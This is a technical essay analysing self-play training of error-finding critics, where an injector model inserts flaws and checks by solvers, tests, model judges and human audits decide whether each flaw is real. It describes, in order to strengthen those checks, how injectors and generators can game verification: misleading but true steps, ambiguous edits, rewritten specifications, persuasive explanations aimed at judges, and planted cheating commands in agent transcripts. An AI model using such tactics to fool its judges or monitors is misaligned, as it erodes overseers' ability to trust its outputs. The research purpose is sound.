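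The rule also gives some protection against wrong reference answers. If the stored answer to the divisibility question is 66, a solver that counts correctly never reaches it, and the team drops the problem. The protection fails when the solver makes the same mistake as the reference answer. Suppose the solver writes that 17 numbers are multiples of both 2 and 3, and most completions from that step end at 66. If the injector changes 17 to 16, the completions end at 67, and the check accepts a correction as a genuine error. The same problem would arise if the reference answer and the solver's answer were based on the same misreading of the task.

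### True steps that lead the solver astray

A more promising strategy is to write a step that is true but misleading. Suppose a partial solution to the divisibility question has counted 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. The original next step is that 16 numbers are in both groups. The injector replaces it with "Adding the two counts gives 50 + 33 = 83." This is true, and a careful solver could still subtract the 16, but a hasty one will answer 83.

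If the solver still has a 30% chance of success after this step, it fails eight times in a row about 6% of the time (0.7^8) and four times in a row 24% of the time. When every completion fails, the check accepts a true statement as an error, and a critic that correctly approves the statement loses the round. The 24% acceptance rate with four completions is well above the 13.2% threshold estimated earlier for SPC, while the 6% rate with eight is below it.

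There is evidence that true steps do lead models astray. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) examined proofs by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and looked for the first departure from the correct proof. In failed proofs, this was far more often a valid but misleading step than an invalid one. Many successful proofs also contained misleading steps, so the model sometimes recovered. InstructGPT is old, and the proportions are surely different for current models, but the distinction between false and unhelpful steps still applies.

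Training can also produce such distractions on purpose. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to write misleading hints for itself. They rewarded the hint writer according to how much the solver's success rate fell, comparing eight attempts without the hint to eight with it. The hint writer learned to produce what the paper calls "half-true" continuations, which start a plausible line of reasoning that fails later. Hints from a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by 4 to 5 points. These hints were added to the problem instead of replacing a step, and some were partly false. But the reward closely resembles SPC's check, and it led to distraction without anyone having to find an outright error.

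An injector may be able to make the solver fail without getting any calculation wrong, by inserting irrelevant text. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) interrupts a model's correct reasoning with some of the same model's reasoning about a different question, to test whether it recovers. An injector could borrow from another problem in the same way, and every sentence it inserted could be true of that problem.

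SPC's own instructions can lead an injector to write such steps. They list "introduction of irrelevant inequality" as an example of an error, but an irrelevant inequality can be true. They also list "incomplete solution", but when the team prepared the critic's first training data, it had critiques rewritten under the instruction that incompleteness does not count as an error. An injector can therefore follow its instructions and write a step that the critic has learned to approve.

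### Real errors that the solver survives

The rule that no completion may succeed also rejects genuine errors. If the injector writes that 17 numbers are multiples of both 2 and 3, a solver may divide 100 by 6 again, find that the count should be 16, and finish correctly. One such recovery makes the check reject the step, and the injector is penalized for a real error.

The table gives the chance that every completion fails, for different chances of success after the altered step.

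| Solver's chance of success after the altered step | 4 completions | 8 completions | 16 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

The check measures only how much a step disrupts the solver, so these numbers apply to true and false steps alike. If a genuine error leaves the solver a 10% chance of recovering, a check that uses eight completions rejects it more often than not. It accepts a true statement that leaves the same chance just as often as it accepts the error.

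*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) confirms that models can sometimes recover from an error when they continue from the same point. How often they recover depends on their training. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite about a tenth of a correct solution so that a solver would go wrong. At first the solver almost never recovered, and usually followed the corrupted text to a wrong answer. After the team trained it to detect and repair the damage, it became much better at recovering.

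A solver with that training would work less well in SPC's check, because it would recover from many of the errors that the check is supposed to confirm. Chen and colleagues used ordinary models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which write short solutions and probably seldom recheck them. Newer reasoning models often do. If a developer swapped one in, the check would probably reject a larger share of genuine errors, and the injector would have to rely on edits that even a careful solver can't recover from.

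Li and colleagues rewarded the rewriting model whenever the solver failed, without checking that the new text was wrong. This is harmless when the aim is to train a solver that copes with any kind of bad text. The same data would be risky for training a critic, because some of the text labelled as an error could be true.

### What the rising attack rate shows

The share of SPC's edits that made the solver fail rose from 21.5% to 25.4% after one round and 33.6% after two. The conference version of the paper also gives the injector's success rate against the first-round critic, which rose only from 12.1% to 13.2% and then 14.8%. Multiplying the two rates shows that the share of all proposals that would pass the check and fool this critic roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.0%. Most of that improvement came from passing the check more often.

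Only someone reading the accepted steps could tell whether the injector was getting better at writing errors or at writing true but misleading steps, and the paper doesn't report that anyone read them. A person with some mathematical training could label a hundred accepted steps from each round in a few days.

The best indirect evidence in SPC's favour is that the critic improved on human-labelled benchmarks, which would be unlikely if most of the steps accepted as flawed were actually correct. A sizeable minority of them could still be correct.

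The starting figure suggests that the check also rejects real errors. Before the game, the injector learned from 13,000 example rewrites based on mistakes that human annotators had marked, yet nearly four in five of its edits did not pass. Some were probably harmless, since a small model can't always write an error on request, but others were presumably real errors from which the solver recovered. The paper doesn't separate the two.

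### Repairs

Changed endings are the easiest to prevent. The check can delete the last line of the injector's solution and have a solver finish it. If the solver reaches the reference answer most of the time, the reasoning was probably sound and the check can reject the solution. For the solution that ends "so the answer is 68", any competent solver would write 67. This test takes a few short completions, but it would also reject a solution with a real error if the solver noticed and repaired the error.

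Errors that cancel out leave the final answer correct, so the check has to compare individual steps. A full reference solution would give 33 multiples of 3 where the injector wrote 34. But a correct solution can also follow a different route, for example by counting the 33 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 and subtracting them from 100. If the check treated every departure from the reference solution as an error, the injector could easily pass it by writing a correct solution that follows a different route.

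More completions help when misleading but true steps disrupt the solver less than genuine errors do. Suppose misleading steps leave the solver a 30% chance of success and genuine errors leave it 10%. With four completions, the check accepts genuine errors about 2.7 times as often as misleading steps. With sixteen, it accepts them about 56 times as often, but it also rejects about four in five genuine errors. If the injector finds misleading steps that leave only a 5% chance, the check accepts them more often than genuine errors, and extra completions widen the gap. The check also needs many completions, about 74 per accepted edit with eight completions for each version of a step and a pass rate of 21.5%.

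Replacing SPC's strict rule with the kind of graded reward Zhang and colleagues use for hints wouldn't help a critic either. A graded reward does credit genuine errors that the solver sometimes recovers from, but it also reliably rewards true steps that distract the solver. If a true step lowers the success rate from 80% to 30%, the injector gets about 0.5 every time, whereas under SPC's rule it would be rewarded only by chance.

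Using several different solvers should work better against distractions that exploit one model's habits. SPC used solutions from three models, but only the model that wrote a solution continued from its altered step. If three solvers each made four attempts to continue from a misleading step, and each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, all twelve would fail only 1.4% of the time. In practice, the failures won't be independent. The hints in *Seirênes* also worked on much larger models from other companies, although the effect there was small. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* cites a similar result for model judges, where wrong answers that fool one judge also fool judges from other families. Requiring every solver to fail would also reject more genuine errors, since any one solver could recover from the error.

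How a solver recovers may be more informative than whether it does. If the solver writes "this count should be 16, not 17", that is evidence that the step was wrong, and it would be odd to reject the edit because the solver recovered. If it instead accepts 83 as the sum and then subtracts 16, that is evidence that the step was true. A check could therefore examine how the completions use the altered step as well as their final answers. A model would have to read the completions, and it can make mistakes.

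Developers could also measure the check's error rate during training by mixing in edits they know are harmless. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes suitable instructions for having a model paraphrase reasoning without changing its content, and for having it write plausible wrong steps. If 3% of the paraphrases passed as genuine flaws, the developers would know roughly how many failures were due to chance. They would also need to include true but misleading steps, which are much more likely than paraphrases to confuse a solver.

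A person can find wrong reference answers by having strong solvers attempt each problem several times, then examining the problems where the solvers agree with one another but not with the reference answer. SPC does a crude version of this by removing problems that its solver never solves, which also removes problems that are merely hard. During training, the problems on which the critic loses are worth checking first. In the example of 1,000 problems, checking the injector's 69 wins would uncover all 20 wrong reference answers.

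None of these measures deals directly with a true step that misleads every solver. To exclude such a step, the check has to establish that it is false as well as harmful. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* applies both conditions when it labels natural mistakes. It counts a segment of reasoning as invalid only if the segment introduces an error and that error prevents the correct answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did the labelling, and people verified its work. Under this definition, "50 + 33 = 83" would count as valid however many solvers it misled. The definition would still miss errors that a solver can recover from, so for training a critic it would make sense to keep the first condition and use the second only to measure how serious the error is.

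## Flaws that depend on how the task is read

A check can show that an edit is wrong only if it is clear what the task requires, and sometimes the wording leaves that open. An ambiguous flaw is an edit where two competent readers of the same task disagree about whether it is wrong. For example, Edit C counts only distinct values, so it returns 2 instead of 3 for the list 2, 5, 5, 8. This is a bug if "how many values" includes repeats and a correction if it doesn't.

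A test can't settle the disagreement, because its writer has already chosen a reading. If the test expects 3, running it shows only that Edit C departs from that reading. Unlike an equivalent edit, Edit C changes the result every time, so rerunning the test gives the same verdict.

The injector gains whenever the critic takes the other reading of the task. Suppose a critic catches 95% of genuine flaws but takes "values" to mean distinct values in 30% of its attempts. The injector then wins 5% of the time with a genuine flaw and 30% of the time with Edit C. The critic can get better at finding bugs without changing the 30%. It could learn to prefer the reading used in the tests, but that helps only if the tests for other tasks follow the same convention.

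Rewards for difficulty can favour ambiguity too. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a system that rewards one model for writing problems on which some, but not all, of another model's answers agree. A problem with two readings easily meets that condition, even if it is trivial to solve under either reading.

### Tests that pick one reading

Real test suites contain many such choices. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a task from the web framework Django whose tests require the program to return the text "0-0-0", although that text appears nowhere in the issue.

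OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have hidden tests that enforce requirements nobody could reasonably infer, and others have tests that are too lenient.

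*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task for Textual, a toolkit for text-based interfaces, that requires a flag showing whether a window is following the newest entries. The task doesn't specify whether the flag should be true whenever the window is at the end, or only when automatic scrolling is also on. The reference solution uses the stricter reading, while all 30 model-written solutions examined use the looser one. The official tests don't cover the difference, but a generated test does, and all 30 solutions failed it.

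An injector could change the reference solution to follow the looser reading. With the generated test in the suite, the check would accept this as an error. A critic that used the same reading as those 30 solutions would find nothing wrong and would lose.

### A misreading that reaches the answer key

Sometimes only one reading is defensible, but the model that writes the work and the model that supplies the answer key both use the same wrong one. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* studies this with a 4-billion-parameter model that writes tasks and then trains on its own solutions to them. The team first fine-tuned the model to misread "at most n" as "less than n" and to count from zero when reading "the k-th smallest".

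In each round, the model received 3,000 requests for tasks. For each, it wrote a one-sentence specification, a program implementing it, and one call to the program. It then made eight attempts to predict the result from the specification and the call, without seeing the program. The system kept tasks on which between one and seven attempts matched the answer key, and trained the model on the matching attempts.

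The team varied the source of the key. One version ran the model's own program, and another ran a program that the original, pre-fine-tuning model had written for the same specification. A control version trained on neither kind of task. The last column shows the share of answers to separate test questions that followed the correct reading of "at most".

| Source of the key | Key on "at most" tasks | Correct answers after three rounds (four runs) |
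|---|---|---|
| The model's own program | The misread count on all 431 tasks audited in the first round of one run | 0% to 3% |
| A program by the original model | The right count on 88% to 94% of audited tasks; the other programs crashed | 23% to 58% |
| Control without such tasks | None | 2% to 4% |

The top row is almost true by construction, as the paper acknowledges, because the fine-tuning had also taught the model to write programs with the misreading. Running such a program can't contradict the misreading, because Python doesn't determine what "at most" means. The same study also examined false beliefs about Python itself, such as the belief that `round` always rounds halves away from zero. Running the model's programs worked well there, because Python determines what `round(54.5)` returns regardless of what the model believes. The share of answers that followed this belief fell from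 about 61% to 4%.

### Three gates

The paper explains these results with three gates that a task must pass before it can directly correct a misreading:

1. Generation: the model writes a task on which the misreading gives a wrong answer.
2. Key: the answer key gives the right answer to that task.
3. Passage: the model reaches the right answer in at least one of its eight attempts, but not in all of them.

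When the model's own program supplied the key, "at most" tasks failed at the key gate. The "k-th smallest" tasks mostly failed at the passage gate. In the first round of one run, the original model's programs gave the right answer on 395 of 428 such tasks, but the trained model misread nearly every one in all eight attempts. Only one task got through in that round, and no more than 28 did in any later round. After six rounds, the trained model still misread the task in 96% of its answers, down from 100%.

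Passing all three gates doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right rule. As it stopped misreading "at most n", it began to count too many values when n was missing from the list, often including the next larger value. After three rounds, 18% to 38% of its answers to such questions were too high. Only 4 of its own 10,924 tasks left n out of the list, so "count everything up to n" and "count up to the nearest value at or above n" gave the same answer on almost all of them. This may explain the error, but the team could not rule out two other explanations.

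### When the specification changes instead

To address the overcounting, the team asked the model for tasks in which n does not appear in the list. In all 2,061 tasks that the team could check, n was in the list. Instead of leaving n out, the model often wrote the request into the specification. Sometimes it added an assumption that n was absent, which its own example violated. At other times it redefined the task with a clause such as "the cap value itself does not count".

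Such a redefinition makes the misreading correct. The original model followed the new specification, so its program gave the same count as the misreading. The team's filter treated agreement between the two programs as a sign that n was absent from the list. In one run, it therefore let between 51 and 83 tasks per round into training with the wrong kind of example, where n was in the list but the key left it out.

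This habit seems to come from the wording of the requests, and probably not from the misreading itself. The original model also added such clauses when it received the same requests, and neither model added them on ordinary "at most" topics.

### What carries over to an injector

This experiment tested task generation without an injector or critic, and the model was not rewarded for writing tasks that fooled anyone. The model was also small, and its misreadings came from repetitive examples. The independent key came from a model that the team knew did not misread "at most". Developers can't usually arrange this, so the paper treats its result as an upper bound on what an independent key can do.

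The problem with the key should also arise in any system where one model writes both the "correct" work and its tests. A model that misreads "at most n" would write `x < n` as the correct solution and tests to match. If the injector changed this to `x <= n`, the tests would fail and the check would accept the correction as an error. A critic with the same misreading would earn a point for reporting it, while a critic that read the task properly would lose one.

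Even an accurate check can't correct a critic that misreads the task the same way on every attempt, because training then has no successful attempt to reinforce.

Rewritten specifications matter only if the injector can influence the task description. In SPC it can't, because the problem stays fixed. In Self-play SWE-RL it has some influence, because it chooses which existing tests the solver receives as a description. The model in the false-belief experiment rewrote specifications without any incentive, and an injector might do so more often if that were rewarded.

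### Models that accept their own mistakes

Another experiment, in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), shows how strongly a model's errors when writing can be linked to its errors when checking. Six small models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged the wrong answers of all six, without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgments.

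Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53, after adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are. If a model accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own comparable wrong answers, and 8.53 means about 90%.

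To test whether models simply favour their own answers, right or wrong, Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. On average, the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for incorrect answers, although the difference was clear in only three of the six models. Having a model solve the question again with its earlier answer hidden helped little. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it.

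These were questions about images, and a wrong diagnosis is different from an ambiguous task. Still, the result is a reason not to let the injector's own model confirm its edits. If the model wrongly judges that an edit breaks the task, a second copy is probably more likely to agree than an unrelated model.

### Freezing the text and writing keys independently

The simplest solution is to freeze the task text before the injector starts and show everyone the same text. This stops the injector from rewriting the specification, but it also excludes genuine flaws in the text, such as a changed comment that no longer matches the code. Such flaws are common in real software, and a critic should be able to find them.

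Freezing doesn't remove ambiguity that is already there, so developers should clarify the text first. Yao and colleagues point out that one sentence and an example would be enough to settle the meaning of the flag in the Textual task. In the running example, adding "Count repeated values each time they appear" would make Edit C a genuine flaw.

Another fix is for someone who has seen neither the injector's edit nor the original program to write the tests or reference solution. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code with tests they wrote from the task description alone. The first set caught about 14% of the faults, and the second caught 25%. Both figures are low, partly because the team had removed the faults that were easiest to detect. Asking the models to reason step by step did not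 remove the effect.

An independent key misses a genuine flaw when its writer makes the same mistake. In the false-belief experiment, the original model also counted from zero on 5% to 34% of the "k-th smallest" tasks, depending on the run. If an injector introduced that error, a key containing the same mistake would agree with the altered program, and the check would reject the edit. A key based only on the task text also misses violations of a project's own conventions, because its writer hasn't seen those conventions.

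### Asking several readers, and dropping disputed edits

One independent writer still supplies only one reading of the task. A check could instead give several readers the task and an input on which the original and the edit differ, then ask each reader for the right output. It would accept the edit as a flaw only if every reader gave the original's output. For Edit C, the input could be the list 2, 5, 5, 8 with n = 5.

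Suppose 70% of readers would answer 3 and 30% would answer 2, while each reader has a 90% chance of giving the right output on a genuine flaw. If the readers judge independently, the results are as follows.

| Number of readers who must agree | Edit C passes | A genuine flaw passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% |

A larger panel of readers therefore rejects most ambiguous flaws, but it also rejects genuine flaws that take some care to verify. Running a program written by each reader would reduce calculation mistakes.

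Repeated answers from one model are far from independent, however. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) used deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of short programming tasks from MBPP. Three models each wrote ten programs per task. On 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect, all ten programs behaved the same on the test inputs. Often all ten implemented a reading that the task's author had not intended.

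This happens with unaltered tasks too. In one, the goal is to return the maximum value in a list of mixed types, and the tests accept only the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take 300 samples per task to be 95% confident that the chance of a different reading is below 1%.

Changing how the readers work may help more than adding readers of the same kind. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports a task on which specifications written through the same language agreed strongly with each other, but the two languages tested favoured different readings of how to handle an empty word. Using different models as readers may also help. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models judged whether an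 agent's work met given requirements, and their sets of errors overlapped by only about 16% to 21% on average. But GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements in coding tasks, and a reader that does this would accept many false flaws as genuine.

The readers could also answer a more precise question. Jin and colleagues had a model turn the disagreement between two answers into a specific question about a medical image, then had a fresh copy of the model answer it without seeing either answer. This lowered the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%, from 58.9% with the best competing method. For Edit C, the question would be whether a value that appears twice counts once or twice. A medical image usually contains the answer, but the task text may not, so readers need to be able to reply that the answer isn't there.

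If they do, the check can drop the edit. Yao and colleagues use a similar rule when they judge solutions. If the task never states a requirement and more than half of the models that solved the task ignore it, they count the requirement as ambiguous and don't penalize any solution for missing it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a recent benchmark of long programming tasks, contain at least one ambiguous requirement. Dropping only the ambiguous requirements would lose much less material than dropping all 29 tasks.

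The rule can discard genuine flaws, which is a particular problem for training critics. As Yao and colleagues concede, models may ignore a perfectly clear requirement, for example because their training never rewarded following it. Violations of such requirements are among the most useful flaws for a critic to learn from, because other models overlook them too. A vote among models can't show whether a requirement was impossible to infer or every model missed it. A developer could send these cases to a person instead of discarding them, and use the answers to clarify the task.

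Dropped edits also need the same penalty as rejected ones, or ambiguity becomes a safe choice for the injector against a strong critic.

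## Checks by model judges and by people

An experiment design or a legal argument has no tests to run and no reference answer. Training a critic on such work therefore requires a model judge or a person to read the injector's edit and decide whether the flaw is real.

Suppose a plan for testing a reading program assigns 200 pupils at random, half to the program and half to ordinary lessons. One edit lets families choose the group instead. This is a genuine flaw, because families who choose the program may differ from the others in ways that affect reading. Another edit cuts the number of pupils to 190, with the explanation that the study can no longer detect an effect. This is almost certainly a false flaw, because losing ten pupils widens the margin of error by less than 3%. A judge might still accept it because the explanation sounds competent.

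### Convincing the judge while escaping the critic

The injector wins when the judge calls an edit an error and the critic doesn't. If the judge and the critic are the same model and read the same text, their verdicts can differ only by chance. If the model flags an edit with probability *q*, the injector wins with probability *q*(1 − *q*). This peaks at 25% when *q* is one half, and is below 5% for an edit that the model flags 95% of the time. The injector therefore does best with edits that the model flags about half the time, whether or not they are errors.

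Developers could require that five readings by the judge agree. The injector's best edit is then one that the model flags about 83% of the time, and such an edit is more likely to be a real error. But even with that edit, the injector wins only 7% of the time.

The model's consistent mistakes also distort the critic's training. If the model overlooks some kind of error, the judge rejects genuine flaws of that kind and the critic never trains on them. If it mistakes a harmless feature for an error, the judge accepts an edit that adds the feature and the critic earns a reward for a false alarm. A judge from another model family shares fewer of these mistakes, but the injector can then win when the judge is wrong and the critic is right.

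A model can still catch gross faults in its own work. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 write benchmarks for research agents, attempt them, and judge their quality. They point out that a model rewarded only for difficulty could write impossible tasks. In one run, the judge rejected the hardest version yet because it was infeasible, and a later version was both harder and acceptable. However, nobody trained Muse Spark to get past the judge, so this result is limited evidence of how the judge would perform against a trained injector.

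### Showing the judge the original and an explanation

An injector can win honestly if the judge knows more than the critic. The critic sees only the altered work, while the judge can also see the original, the exact edit and the injector's explanation. A good flaw is then hard for the critic to find but easy for the judge to confirm. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert errors into research papers and return the original passage, the altered one and an explanation for each error. Without that material, the best model located only 39.1% of the errors, given ten guesses per paper.

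Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured how much naming a proposed error helps a judge. On research-level mathematics, the open model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher error score than a randomly chosen good one.

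The explanation also lets the injector influence the judge without alerting the critic. Any wording, true or false, that makes the judge more likely to accept an edit raises the injector's reward. The contractors who described their own bugs for CriticGPT had much less reason to mislead anyone. In the Meta system described earlier, a comment about a bug often made the detector accept a harmless edit, even though no model had been trained to write such comments.

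Judges can also go wrong when they are given no explanation. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and had a model add one flaw to each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. Other models then had to pick the sounder of the two designs. They tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. One model excused a leak of information into the training data because the design disclosed it.

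The order of the two designs also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single comparisons, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of the pairs.

Training against a judge exposes more of these weaknesses, even when the judge is the stronger model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

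One defence is to hide the explanation and the labels. The judge sees both versions in both orders, and the check accepts the edit only if the judge prefers the original each time. A judge that guesses would pass a harmless edit 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first version would never pass it. The cost is a high false rejection rate on subtle flaws. Claude Opus 5 preferred the original in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs in *Tampered ML*, so this rule would have rejected the other 22%, many of which were probably genuine. (The team had already removed pairs that other models found easy.)

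### What keeps faithful text out of Hallucination Self-Play

In Hallucination Self-Play, published in July 2026, the detector acts as the critic and also supplies the generator's reward. The generator gets a higher reward when the detector fails to flag its text, so at first it turned to faithful answers. Yang and colleagues stopped this with two gates that don't depend on the detector's verdict.

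- The first gate looks for the correct answer, which comes from a question-answering dataset. A text passes if neither a string search nor a model finds the answer or another name for it.
- The second gate extracts names and similar items from the text. A text passes if it mentions one that appears in neither the question nor the source documents.

A text earns the detector's reward if it passes either gate and earns nothing if it fails both. An ordinary faithful answer fails both, because it contains the correct answer and takes its names from the source. Refusals and evasive replies would pass the first gate, so they receive −1.

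The team tested each part by removing it. They counted how many of 500 texts earned a positive reward and would go into the detector's training, and they read ten texts from each version themselves.

| Version | Truly hallucinated, of ten read | Texts kept, of 500 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 | 91 | 0.288 |
| Without the penalty for evasive replies | 7 | 277 | 0.333 |
| Without the gates | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |

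Each version was tested on ten texts, so the true share could be as low as 55% for the full system and as high as 31% without the gates, but the gap is still clear. The average reward of 1.000 doesn't fit the published formula, under which a text earns 0 if no reading flags it and 0.9 if exactly one does, so no text can earn 1. The run without gates must have used a different rule, or the paper reports the reward differently there. That run shows that the generator can win with faithful text, but not how often it would under the published rule.

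The gates make mistakes too. A faithful answer that writes "United Kingdom" where the source has "UK" might count as introducing a new name. The gates can also reject a real hallucination. If a document names a bridge's city, architect and engineer, and the question asks for the city, a text that gives the right city but swaps the architect and the engineer fails both gates.

To stop the generator from gaming the check, the method relies mainly on the stored answers and the source documents, which the reading program in the first example doesn't have. The method therefore doesn't carry over to work that only a judge can assess.

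### Judges that have no reference answer

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also from July 2026, tests training in which the judge's verdict is the only reward. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. It had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against hidden reference answers stayed at about 0.20.

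That judge passed wrong answers as correct. The experiment didn't test whether a judge of inserted errors would pass false flaws as genuine, but an injector that needs a judge's approval has the same incentive to make its output convincing, whether or not it is right.

Larger judges and panels of judges didn't solve the problem. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in training, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after. For a panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to approve, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 65%, averaged over three runs. When the panel itself supplied the reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often.

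When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown, it accepted 1.2%. The judge has to be able to solve the problem, though. In a similar test on programming problems, writing down an answer first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

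The protection would be weaker for inserted errors. A judge that has committed to its own answer passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. But if the check counts every disagreement with the judge as an error, any mistake by the judge can make a harmless edit count as a flaw. The more relevant figure is therefore the share of correct answers the judge rejected, which was about 3% when the judge in the experiment solved the problems without seeing the answers. The check would be stronger if it accepted an edit only when the judge's answer matches the original answer and differs from the altered one. A harmless edit that leaves the answer unchanged can't meet both conditions.

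A study design has no single answer for the judge to commit to, but the judge could list what the design needs, such as random assignment and enough pupils, before seeing the edit. The paper leaves this kind of commitment to future work.

### Validators that settle one named error

OSVerify, a system by Nie, Ye and colleagues, separates finding errors from confirming them. A proposer searches a mathematical solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller parts. A validator then checks each proposed error against the full solution and labels it substantial, minor or not real. A minor error is real but doesn't invalidate the solution. An injector facing this validator couldn't win with an imaginary error or a misprint, as long as the labels were right.

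The validator reads each proposed error 16 times, and the system rejects a solution if the validator calls any one error substantial in enough of those readings. The table shows the share of invalid solutions the system rejected with gpt-oss-120b when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. The baseline takes 16 votes on the whole solution.

| Method | Putnam100 (competition problems) | Hard2Verify (competition problems) | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
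|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on whole solutions | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On average, people would have 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than with voting, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions it used for scoring.

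For the training labels, the team marked every error proposed in a valid solution as not substantial. For an invalid solution, the untrained validator saw the reference answer and judged each proposed error five times. The team labeled the error substantial if the validator judged it so at least three times, and otherwise discarded it.

The validator therefore trained on no imaginary errors in invalid solutions, so it may have learned partly to judge whether the whole solution is valid. Such a validator would still catch harmless edits to correct work, but it might accept an edit whose actual error differs from the one the injector describes. The proposer also never trained to fool the validator, so the results don't show how the validator would fare against an injector that did.

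*RLAC* (2025) uses a separate validator to decide whether an error is real. One model writes short biographies, and a critic picks the sentence most likely to be wrong and states the supposedly false claim in at most eight words. The validator first checks that the sentence really makes that claim, because otherwise the critic could invent an error and attribute it to the text. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is false, and the writer earns it if the claim is true.

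The larger of two models wrote eight-sentence biographies in which the share of correct facts reached 0.889, compared with 0.867 when it was trained with a method that checks every fact. Training took about 77,000 checks, while the other method took 439,000. When the team replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the smaller model scored 0.607, compared with 0.619 before training and 0.817 with real verdicts. The same fact-checking tool supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from writing in a way the tool scores highly rather than from greater accuracy.

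An injector could submit its flaws in the same form, as a location and a short claim. The validator would then read much less text that might persuade it, but it would still need a source that settles the claim, and it can't look up on Wikipedia whether 190 pupils are enough.

### Two model auditors, then people

Li, Jin and colleagues combined model judges with people to build HackBench, a benchmark for finding the places where AI research agents cheat on their metric. GLM-5.2 inserted cheating commands into transcripts of honest work and changed the later output to match. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then checked whether each insertion really was cheating and whether the later output was consistent with it. People annotated only the cases where the two judges disagreed. The benchmark contains 128 transcripts with planted cheating and 41 with natural cheating that people had audited.

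The two auditors could confirm the commands more easily than they could find them. When they had to locate the cheating in HackBench themselves, they scored only 52 and 51 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

This procedure saves much human work, but no person sees a false flaw that both models accept. Two models that each wrongly accept 10% of false flaws would both accept only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but mistakes rarely are. In the programming test in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, three judges all accepted the same wrong program 2.4 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. GLM-5.2 was not rewarded for fooling the auditors, but a trained injector would be rewarded for finding edits that both accept. People should therefore also read a random sample of the cases on which the auditors agree.

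### How many flaws to audit, and which ones

If people audit a random sample of 100 flaws from a large group and find no false ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the group are false. If a share *r* of the group were false, the sample would contain no false flaws with probability (1 − *r*)^100, which is just under 5% for *r* = 3%. When an audit finds no false flaws, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number audited, so lowering it to 1% requires auditing about 300 flaws and finding none false. One false flaw among 100 raises the limit to 4.7%, and three raise it to 7.6%.

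A limit of 3% applies only to the group that was sampled, and the audit should sample the injector's wins because those are what training reinforces. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, if the critic misses one genuine flaw in twenty, false flaws make up 1.1% of the edits that pass the check but 17% of the injector's wins. A random sample of 100 passed edits would contain no false flaws about a third of the time, whereas a sample of 100 wins would contain about 17.

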